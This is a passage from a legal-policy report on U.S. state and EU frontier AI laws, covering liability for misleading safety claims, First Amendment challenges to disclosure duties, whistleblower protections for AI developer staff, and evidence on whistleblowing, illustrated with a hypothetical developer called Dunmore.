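Regulators have already used older laws against exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $225,000 and $175,000. Delphia had told clients that it used machine learning to analyse their personal data and choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had no such system and kept making the claim after admitting this to the agency's examiners. The SEC relied on provisions of investment adviser law that require only negligence, so it did not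 need to prove fraud.

The FTC's case against DoNotPay is closer to Dunmore's. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer, and in early 2025 it finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

Both cases settled without an admission of wrongdoing, so no judge ruled on a contested argument. The companies were also small, and their claims were about how well a product worked. Still, the regulators found a specific claim, asked for the records behind it, and found none. The same method would work against a frontier developer.

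### Four statements tested

Suppose that Dunmore publishes four statements about its next model.

**"An outside laboratory tested this model for biological risk before release."** If no laboratory did, the statement breaks California's rules on both catastrophic risk and framework compliance, and Dunmore's only real defence is good faith. The case is harder if the laboratory tested an earlier version and Dunmore then trained the model for another month. The statement is still arguably true, because people often use one name for every version of a model. But it would be misleading if the extra training could have changed what the model can do, because readers care about the version they can use.

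**"The model stayed below our danger threshold in four separate tests."** This is true, but Dunmore omits a fifth test, which the model failed. The Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from silence in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), a case about Rule 10b-5. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if he says nothing. Dunmore's statement is the same kind of half-truth, and it would probably violate SB 53 too.

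If Dunmore said nothing about testing, it would have made no misleading statement, although its transparency report would be incomplete. Outside the required reports, silence is usually lawful. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would expressly make it a violation "to omit a material fact" in one type of certification that a developer would file with the Attorney General.

Dunmore might also say that it left out the fifth test because the test was faulty. If its scientists had investigated and had good reasons to think so, the omission might be reasonable. But reporting the result and explaining the fault would be much safer.

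Suppose a developer says, "We expect our safeguards to stop anyone from getting weapons instructions from this model," and a hobbyist gets past them a week after the release. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued over some of them. The court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable reader would expect to know. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

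A reader of Dunmore's forecast would assume that somebody had tried to break the safeguards. If skilled testers had spent weeks trying and failed, the forecast would be lawful, even though the hobbyist broke them. It would be misleading if nobody had tried, or if a tester had succeeded the day before release. *Omnicare* concerned a securities statute, so it does not bind a court interpreting SB 53. It will probably influence such a court anyway, because the good-faith exception raises similar questions about whether the speaker was sincere and had grounds for the statement.

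Courts usually treat a statement like **"Safety is our priority"** as puffery, meaning sales talk too vague for anyone to prove false or reasonably rely on. Dunmore could probably say it lawfully even on the day it skipped the test. But a general slogan is harder to dismiss as puffery when a company repeats it alongside specific figures that support it. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors sued over the company's statements that it put safety first and had a low accident rate, and a federal court refused to dismiss the case.

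### Does the ban reward vague promises?

The most specific of Dunmore's four statements is the easiest to punish, and the vaguest is almost impossible to punish. Critics can reasonably object that this gives developers even more reason to write vague frameworks. If Dunmore promises only that it "may consult outside experts where appropriate", it can skip the test and truthfully report that it complied. The public would be worse off than before the law, because it would have lost a promise that Dunmore might have kept.

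Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points to potential exposure wherever a company's practices diverge from its published commitments. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) warns that misleading statements or disclosures may now result in civil liability. A cautious company could easily conclude that it should keep its commitments vague, though neither law firm recommends this.

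One reply is that a framework can be too vague to comply with the law. ZwillGen thinks developers may have to make their existing documents more specific to satisfy SB 53. This seems optimistic, because California requires a framework only to describe how the developer "approaches" each required topic. "We consult outside experts where appropriate" describes an approach, even though it contains little information.

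New York's text is more helpful because the State Senate's version requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same topics. From January 2027, New York's Attorney General could argue that Dunmore's sentence does not meet that requirement. Developers will probably prefer to publish one framework for the whole country, so New York's standard might become the practical minimum in California too. Nobody knows yet how much detail a New York court would require.

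The objection is weaker for reports about the past, such as which tests a company has already run. These are risky only if they are wrong, which the company can check, whereas a promise is risky because circumstances change and the company may later want to break it.

The law may discourage developers from voluntarily being candid about safety. SB 53 encourages them to disclose more than the minimum but does not require it, and a lawyer could point out that every optional disclosure is another statement the state can examine. A company might therefore decide not to publish a blog post about a worrying experiment. The good-faith exception should protect an honest account, but a nervous company may not want to rely on an exception that no court has interpreted.

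The objection seems right about promises, at least in California, but it supports adding minimum requirements to frameworks more than it supports weakening the ban. If the law required an outside test for biological risk, Dunmore couldn't avoid the test by rewriting a sentence. Comparing the frameworks that developers published before and after January 2026 would help show how large the problem is.

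### Does the First Amendment allow these rules?

The First Amendment limits the government's power both to punish speech and to compel it. The ban on misleading statements punishes speech, while the duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports compel it. Courts analyse punished and compelled speech separately.

The ban is easy to defend when a developer is describing its product to customers, because the Constitution does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. But the ban also covers other speech. Suppose Dunmore's chief executive writes a newspaper article opposing a new safety bill and claims that models like his could never help anyone build a weapon. His claim is about catastrophic risk from the company's models, but it is also political speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected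 the idea that false statements lack protection simply because they are false.

A court could still uphold a penalty if the article misreported a test result, but would be much more reluctant if it only gave an unusually optimistic view of the danger. The good-faith exception offers limited help because it requires the statement to be reasonable, and judges do not want to decide which opinions in a political debate are reasonable. Courts would most likely keep the ban but limit it to verifiable claims about a developer's own models and practices.

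The duty to publish is more open to First Amendment challenge. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed the government to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, provided that the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to apply this lenient test to a California law requiring certain pregnancy clinics to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. Its reasons were that the notices weren't about the clinics' own services and that abortion is a controversial topic.

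*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the most worrying precedent for SB 53. California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they moderated them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this probably compelled non-commercial speech on controversial subjects and was probably unconstitutional. A developer could argue that SB 53 also makes companies explain their views on a controversial subject, since experts disagree sharply about whether AI poses catastrophic risks.

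California can answer that a social media company that defines hate speech is judging other people's opinions, whereas a developer's frontier framework describes what it does to its own product. SB 53 does not require anyone to declare that AI is dangerous. A developer that thinks the risks are exaggerated can say so in its framework, as long as it describes its thresholds and safeguards accurately.

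A case about another California law, AB 2013, may indicate which argument will succeed. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025 and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

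In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. He treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they help the public choose between a company's model and a competitor's. xAI had argued that California was really trying to influence what its models say by targeting their training data, but the judge found nothing in the statute to support this.

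xAI also argued that forcing it to reveal trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation. As Mondaq recounts, the judge accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but he found xAI's claims too abstract. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing. This argument would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

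In its preliminary ruling, the court found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and in July the state told the Ninth Circuit that the law advanced "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Weld, 2026, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). At a hearing on November 18, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). This is a bad sign for xAI, although it is not a decision.

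Even a clear victory for California would not settle the matter for SB 53. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit recently let California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to disclose indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If the court drew that line partly because a company can measure its own emissions but has to speculate about future risk, SB 53 is similarly vulnerable on statements about whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, which are partly predictions, unlike statements about which tests a developer ran.

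Judge Bernal's reasoning also fits some of SB 53's duties better than others. A transparency report comes out with a product, so customers can use it to compare models. The summaries of risks from internal use go only to the state, so California would have to defend them on a different ground, as ordinary reporting to a regulator, which courts usually tolerate.

If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the rest of SB 53 could survive, because the legislature made its provisions severable. Developers would still have to tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but a developer could withdraw its framework, and the state would then have none of that developer's promises to enforce.

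## What protection does a whistleblower at an AI developer have?

A frontier developer in California may not punish an employee for reporting a violation of SB 53 to the authorities, and the employee can sue if it does. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected if they report a catastrophic danger that involves no violation of the law. Independent contractors have neither protection, and SB 53 does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press.

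### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws for private companies mostly protect workers who report illegal conduct. California's general law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, works this way, and before 2026 it did not cover much of what worried people inside AI developers. Suppose that in 2024 a tester found that her company's next model gave useful instructions for spreading a dangerous virus, and her managers planned to release it anyway. No AI statute required them to hold it back. If she had warned the Attorney General, she would probably have been reporting a danger that broke no law, and section 1102.5 would not have protected her job.

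Exit agreements added to the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Refusing put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' equity and released most of them from the promise.

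In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked developers to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted developers to tolerate open criticism and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They accepted that people raising concerns should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

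A month later, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, the federal securities regulator, about OpenAI's staff agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward the SEC might pay them. An SEC rule bars companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations, and the agency has enforced it over contract wording alone. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements made departing employees waive such rewards. OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. It later published its internal policy on raising concerns.

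SB 53 narrowed the legal gap in two ways. It turned safety promises into legal duties, so section 1102.5 of the Labor Code now protects any employee who reports a broken promise as a violation of the law. It also added section 1107.1, which protects some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken the law.

Even so, SB 53 would have done little for Kokotajlo, who wanted to warn the public. It bans contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to officials or managers, but it doesn't ban non-disparagement agreements as such. Another California law, in force since 2022, bars exit agreements that prohibit a worker from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. A former employee could argue that this leaves her free to talk about violations of a safety framework. But the legislature wrote that law mainly to address harassment and discrimination, so a court might not apply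 it to safety frameworks.

### A safety tester goes to the Attorney General

One engineer at Dunmore was supposed to send the model to the outside laboratory for the test that the company skipped. Her case shows how section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, works.

She counts as a covered employee, but it is less clear which of her colleagues do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could cover a substantial share of a laboratory's staff, including anyone with information security duties, while a narrow one might cover only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risk. A court may have to choose between these readings. Employees who report violations are protected either way, because section 1102.5 covers all of them, but the choice determines who is protected when reporting a danger that doesn't break the law.

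To be protected, she needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She knows that Dunmore promised the test, that she never sent the model, and that the company claimed to have completed its evaluations. If the vice-president had secretly hired a second laboratory to run the test, her belief would be wrong, but she would still be protected. A rumour alone would probably not be enough.

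Reporting a danger would be harder for her. Suppose Dunmore ran every promised test and the model passed, but she thinks the tests missed a way of getting it to give instructions for a nerve agent. To be protected, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger reached the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. The Institute for Law & AI worries that people will stay quiet because they can't estimate the harm from a new technology that precisely, and points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify.

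The engineer can probably meet the threshold, because a nerve agent could plausibly kill more than 50 people and she doesn't have to prove that it would. A colleague who thinks that a chatbot encourages suicide would find it much harder. The chatbot might contribute to hundreds of deaths, but they would occur one at a time, and suicide isn't one of the kinds of harm SB 53 lists.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a "federal authority", anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline and doesn't have to warn her manager first. SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that it includes members of Congress. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, is not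 on the list, but an employee can still report a violation to it under section 1102.5 because it is a government agency.

The California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Models* (SB 53) exempts a whistleblower's report from public records requests but does not require the Attorney General's office to keep her name confidential.

Every large frontier developer must provide a way for covered employees to report anonymously inside the company. It must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation, so in practice it needs a way to message someone it can't identify. At least once a quarter, it must also show the disclosures and its responses to its officers and directors.

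If the engineer accuses an officer, the company no longer has to show that officer her report, but the text doesn't forbid it from doing so. Connecticut's law forbids this, which seems much safer for her.

Her anonymity would be hard to protect in any case, because only a few people at Dunmore knew that the model never went to the laboratory. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. It also found that an employee may use the internal channel if she believes her report in good faith, but is protected from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause. Someone who honestly reports a hunch may therefore have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company works out who she is and fires her.

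### Proving retaliation

Suppose the engineer calls the hotline and Dunmore demotes her three weeks later, saying she had been missing deadlines. She must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the demotion. It doesn't have to be the main reason, and the timing helps her case.

The burden of proof then shifts to Dunmore, which must show by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard for a civil case, that it would have demoted her for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had never reported anything. Written warnings from before the report would help Dunmore, but a critical review written a week afterwards would look suspicious. In *Lawson v. PPG* (2022), California's Supreme Court considered the same test in the state's general whistleblower law and held that a worker does not also have to prove the employer's stated reason was false.

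The burden of proof matters because outsiders often can't tell why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Here, the shifted burden puts much of the risk of unclear evidence on the employer. But it applies only if the law protected the original complaint. A child-safety concern is not ordinarily a report of catastrophic risk under SB 53, so the employee would have to show that she had reported a suspected violation of some law.

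If the engineer sues, she can ask for a temporary injunction, such as one restoring her to her job while the case continues. She only needs to show reasonable cause to believe that Dunmore violated the section. The judge must also consider whether her treatment would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. This temporary relief may be the most useful remedy, since a final judgment could take years and a safety engineer locked out of the company can't watch what happens to the model.

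The law is less clear on whether a whistleblower can recover damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that covered employees may pursue damages as well as lawyers' fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the statute for its ambiguous remedies and its lack of compensatory and punitive damages. Section 1107.1 expressly allows lawyers' fees and does not list damages, but it preserves remedies under other state laws. The engineer could probably rely on those, though Dunmore's lawyers could argue otherwise.

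The state can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this will not deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, which seems right. A private suit could cost the employer much more if the engineer lost a large salary and shares she had not yet earned.

### Who was left out of SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. The final amendment limited the new section to covered employees, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, the outlet reports. One person it cites said companies wanted less risk of bad publicity and lost trade secrets.

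This is a serious omission because developers often hire contractors to test their models. The scientists at the outside laboratory in Dunmore's case, for example, may be the only people outside the company who know that no model arrived, but if they tell the Attorney General, Dunmore can give its next contract to another laboratory. If Dunmore punishes an employee's husband, who also works there, for her report, SB 53 gives him no protection of his own.

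Some workers whom a developer calls contractors may legally be employees. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows that he is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. A tester who spends a year at Dunmore's office probing its models might qualify as an employee under this test. But he would have to decide whether to speak up long before a judge ruled on whether the law protected him.

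SB 53 doesn't mention former employees either. Dunmore cannot make a covered employee sign away her right to report, but it is unclear how far the section protects her if she first contacts the Attorney General after leaving.

### Protection in other places

The Illinois General Assembly copied most of California's whistleblower section and added Illinois's emergency agency to the list of who can receive reports. It left out the rules on burden of proof, injunctions and lawyers' fees, so an employee would have to seek a remedy under Illinois's general Whistleblower Act.

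That general act is broader than the AI section. It protects an employee who reports in good faith a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" to the government or a supervisor, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. An Illinois sales assistant who honestly believes that a model could kill ten people therefore has protection that a sales assistant in California would lack.

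From January 1, 2027, the general act will also forbid employers from punishing an employee who, in good faith, reveals or threatens to reveal a breach of the AI act. Unlike the clauses about dangers and other violations, this clause does not specify who must receive the report. On a plain reading, it protects an employee who tells a newspaper that her company broke its safety framework. She would have a respectable argument for protection, but a court might decide that the legislature meant to cover only reports to the recipients specified in the other clauses.

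The whistleblower protections in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) took effect on October 1, 2026. Large developers have until January 1, 2027 to set up an anonymous reporting channel. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades human control only if the model also helps with a weapon or commits a listed crime or a cyberattack. The Attorney General can collect a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation and can also ask for an injunction.

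The Connecticut text also has a gap. It forbids a developer to make or enforce a "rule, regulation, policy or contract" that allows retaliation, but it doesn't plainly forbid a manager to fire a covered employee with no policy behind the decision. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the section as banning retaliation itself, which is surely what legislators intended. An employee who reports illegal conduct can rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead, but one who reports a danger that breaks no law may need a court to accept the broader reading.

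New York's RAISE Act has no comparable protections, as Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) confirms. But section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which covers every industry, protects current and former employees and many individual contractors who report either a violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger. A worker can win reinstatement, lost pay and, if the retaliation was wilful or malicious, punitive damages. A contractor who tests models is therefore better protected in New York than in California, even though, of the two states, only California has passed a whistleblower section for AI.

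The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former workers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons. The Directive protects reports of breaches, so it has the same gap as California's old law, but the gap is smaller in practice. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a developer that ignores a serious danger has probably broken that duty.

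The European AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a model provider can use it to send an anonymous report in any official EU language, and the office can reply without learning who sent it. An engineer employed in San Francisco can use the tool too, but she may struggle to invoke the EU Whistleblower Directive against her employer because the Directive works through member states' laws.

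| Law | Who has protection | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Does it cover going to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 and general law | All employees for violations; covered employees for dangers | Only a catastrophic risk | Not expressly |
| Illinois, SB 315 and general law | Employees | Yes | Possibly, for violations of the AI act |
| Connecticut, 2026 act and general law | Employees for violations; covered employees for dangers | Only a catastrophic risk, narrowly defined | Not expressly |
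| New York, general law | Current and former employees, many individual contractors | Yes | No |
| EU Directive | Workers, contractors and others with a work connection | Not in principle, but the AI Act's duties are broad | Yes, under conditions |
| Federal bill (not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes | No |

### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give workers across the country the same basic protection. It covers reports about three things:

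- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

Under the bill, a worker could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, a member of Congress or a manager. It has no threshold of 50 deaths, and workers could report weak security without waiting for a theft. However, breaking SB 53 is not a violation of federal law, so the Dunmore engineer would have to present the skipped test as a failure to respond to a danger. That should be possible for a test about biological weapons.

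A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If she had no final decision after 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A worker who won would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. If she had lost $300,000 in pay, she would receive $600,000 before interest and other damages.

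The bill would also bar any waiver of these rights, including through an agreement to take disputes to private arbitration. SB 53 has no clause about arbitration, so a developer in California may be able to move a retaliation case out of public view. A state could not easily add such a clause, because federal law generally requires state courts to enforce arbitration agreements, but Congress can make an exception with a short clause.

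The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

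The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes it by then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Grassley, a Republican, will have less control over the Senate's agenda, but three of the bill's six original sponsors are Democrats, so one of them could easily reintroduce it.

A separate House package might replace the state laws. It began as a draft called the Great American AI Act, which included its own whistleblower protections. The office of one of the draft's two authors says it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the package also replaced the whistleblower sections of those laws, employees would depend on whatever protections Congress enacted instead.

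### A contractor talks to a journalist

Suppose a biologist works for Dunmore on a six-month contract. He ran the automated quiz the company used instead of the outside test, and he thinks the quiz was worthless. He tells a journalist, who publishes the story. Dunmore ends his contract and threatens to sue him for breaking his confidentiality agreement.

SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't protect a contractor who takes his concerns to a journalist, because it doesn't cover contractors. Even if he persuaded a court that he was really an employee, a journalist is not among the permitted recipients. New York's law would count him as a worker but would not protect a disclosure to the press, and neither would the federal bill. In Illinois he could try to rely on the new clause about violations of the AI act, if a court accepted that he was an employee.

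He would have the best chance of protection in the EU, if he had done the same work for a Dunmore office in Dublin. The Directive protects a person who goes public after reporting to the authorities and getting no appropriate response in time, usually three months. He could also go straight to the press if he reasonably believed that there was an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that the authorities would probably not act or would expose him to retaliation. Impatience with the regulator would not meet the first of these conditions, but a model already on sale that might help someone make a biological weapon could.

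In California he would have been wiser to go to the Attorney General. Dunmore could still have ended his contract. But since 2016, federal trade secrets law has given immunity to individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers contractors as well as employees. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, or disclosures by someone who reports a danger without suspecting a violation.

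An employee who reports a danger may keep her job, but SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to investigate. An official could set her report aside for a year while the public used the model. If the danger breaks no law, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene at all, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to worry about what a whistleblower might disclose. A report on a biological test could contain instructions the developer is trying to keep from the public, and details of a security weakness could help a thief copy the model's weights. Competitors would pay a great deal for training methods. An employee who sees only part of a project may also misunderstand it, and a false alarm can damage a company before anyone corrects it.

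These concerns weigh most heavily against a general right to go public and much less against reports to the government, which are all that most American laws protect. An official who receives a report does not compete with Dunmore and has no reason to publish its training methods. An employee can usually explain that a test never took place without handing over the test questions, and SB 53 does not give her permission to take a copy of the model.

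The security objection still has some merit, because a state hotline may not be a safe place to send instructions for making a virus. Illinois requires its officials to protect developers' own reports about internal risks and to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. It doesn't set the same rule for whistleblowers' reports, and California's section has no detailed security rules for them either. States should give officials a secure way to receive technical evidence. Excluding contractors doesn't make a hotline safer, and a contractor with no protected way to report to the government may be more tempted to contact a journalist.

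Employers can also object that an employee who expects to lose her job might file a report to make herself harder to dismiss. This will sometimes happen, and the demanding standard of proof makes it expensive for a company to respond. But the employee still needs reasonable cause for her report, and a company that keeps honest records of poor performance has a good defence. SB 53 also expressly lets a developer discipline or dismiss her for unrelated conduct, even while a temporary injunction is in force.

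## Do whistleblower laws uncover violations that regulators would miss?

Employees expose wrongdoing that regulators miss, and they seem to do it more often when the law offers them a financial reward. The evidence that legal protection alone leads more of them to report is weaker. The main studies cover accounting fraud and false billing, so applying their findings to AI developers takes some guesswork.

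### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; final version in the Journal of Finance, 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept 216 cases after excluding foreign companies, smaller companies and suits that looked frivolous. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to work out who first brought the fraud to light. For example, they credited a regional edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing the Enron scandal, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

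Employees exposed 17% of the frauds. Industry regulators and the media exposed 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%. According to the researchers, employees exposed more because they often learn about a fraud through their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it.

The 17% represents 27 cases, so it can't be a share of all 216, and every finding about employees is based on a small group. The study also leaves out frauds that nobody exposed. Because almost all the cases settled, some of the alleged frauds may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

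The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a federal law passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, protected employees of listed companies from retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that employees exposed more frauds afterwards, but they had only about two years of cases under the new law, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

Auditors' share of exposed frauds changed much more, rising from 6% to 24% after their profession adopted a standard in October 2002 that gave them greater responsibility for detecting fraud. This is encouraging for the annual audits that Illinois will require of large AI developers. But half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. An auditor chosen and paid by an AI developer would face similar pressure.

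### What an insider adds to a case

*The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) compares the outcomes of enforcement actions with and without a whistleblower. It covers 1,133 actions by the SEC and the Justice Department over false financial statements between 1978 and 2012, of which 145 involved a whistleblower. The comparison controls for the length and seriousness of the violation, the size of the company, the number of senior executives named and whether the company had cooperated.

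When a whistleblower was involved, penalties against the company were $76.96 million higher on average, and prison sentences for employees were 21.55 months longer. The researchers attributed about 21% of all penalties in the period to whistleblowers, or 27.5% using a second method meant to correct for differences between cases with and without whistleblowers.

The study doesn't prove that regulators would have missed the violations. Regulators brought every case in the sample, and the study counts any complaint made before the proceedings ended, so some whistleblowers may have come forward after the investigation began. People may also be more willing to report the worst frauds, in ways the controls don't capture. The study better supports the narrower claim that cases with an insider's help end in heavier punishment.

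That would still matter a lot for AI. Even if California's Attorney General already suspected the fictional developer Dunmore, the engineer who was supposed to arrange the skipped outside test could explain what the company's automated quiz left out and say which messages to ask for.

Call and colleagues found that the whole enforcement process took about 10 months longer when a whistleblower was involved, an increase of 10.9%, which implies that it ordinarily lasted more than seven years. The published article, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), also reports that regulators began proceedings sooner in cases with a whistleblower. An insider may help investigators start early and then give them more to investigate, which could explain both findings. A developer could release many models in seven years, so the early start is probably the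 more useful of the two effects.

### How the government pays for information

California, New York and Illinois do not pay people who report violations of their frontier AI laws. Two large federal programmes do pay whistleblowers, and they work differently.

The SEC pays people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The whistleblowers in a case share 10% to 30% of the money the agency collects. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency presumes that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if the award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower, such as having taken part in the misconduct. The awards come from a fund financed by violators' sanctions. Whistleblowers get no award if the SEC collects no money, as happened in 2025 to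 someone whose information had saved investigators considerable time.

*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, an average of about $2.4 million each. The National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* gives the figures for earlier years.

| Fiscal year | Tips received | SEC enforcement actions | Whistleblower awards |
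|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 784 | about $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,000 | 583 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 456 | about $60 million |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 348 | about $158 million |

Tips rose by 44% over these years while enforcement actions fell by 56%, so more tips don't necessarily lead to more cases. The current SEC leadership has chosen to bring fewer cases, and a state attorney general could also do so despite receiving many tips through a whistleblower hotline. The award totals in the last column are a poor measure of whether tips are getting better, because awards often relate to tips from several years earlier and one very large award can change a year's total.

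The False Claims Act goes further by letting a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf, in what is called a "qui tam" suit. The act makes anyone who knowingly cheats the federal government out of money liable for triple damages. The government may take over the suit or leave it to the whistleblower, who typically receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

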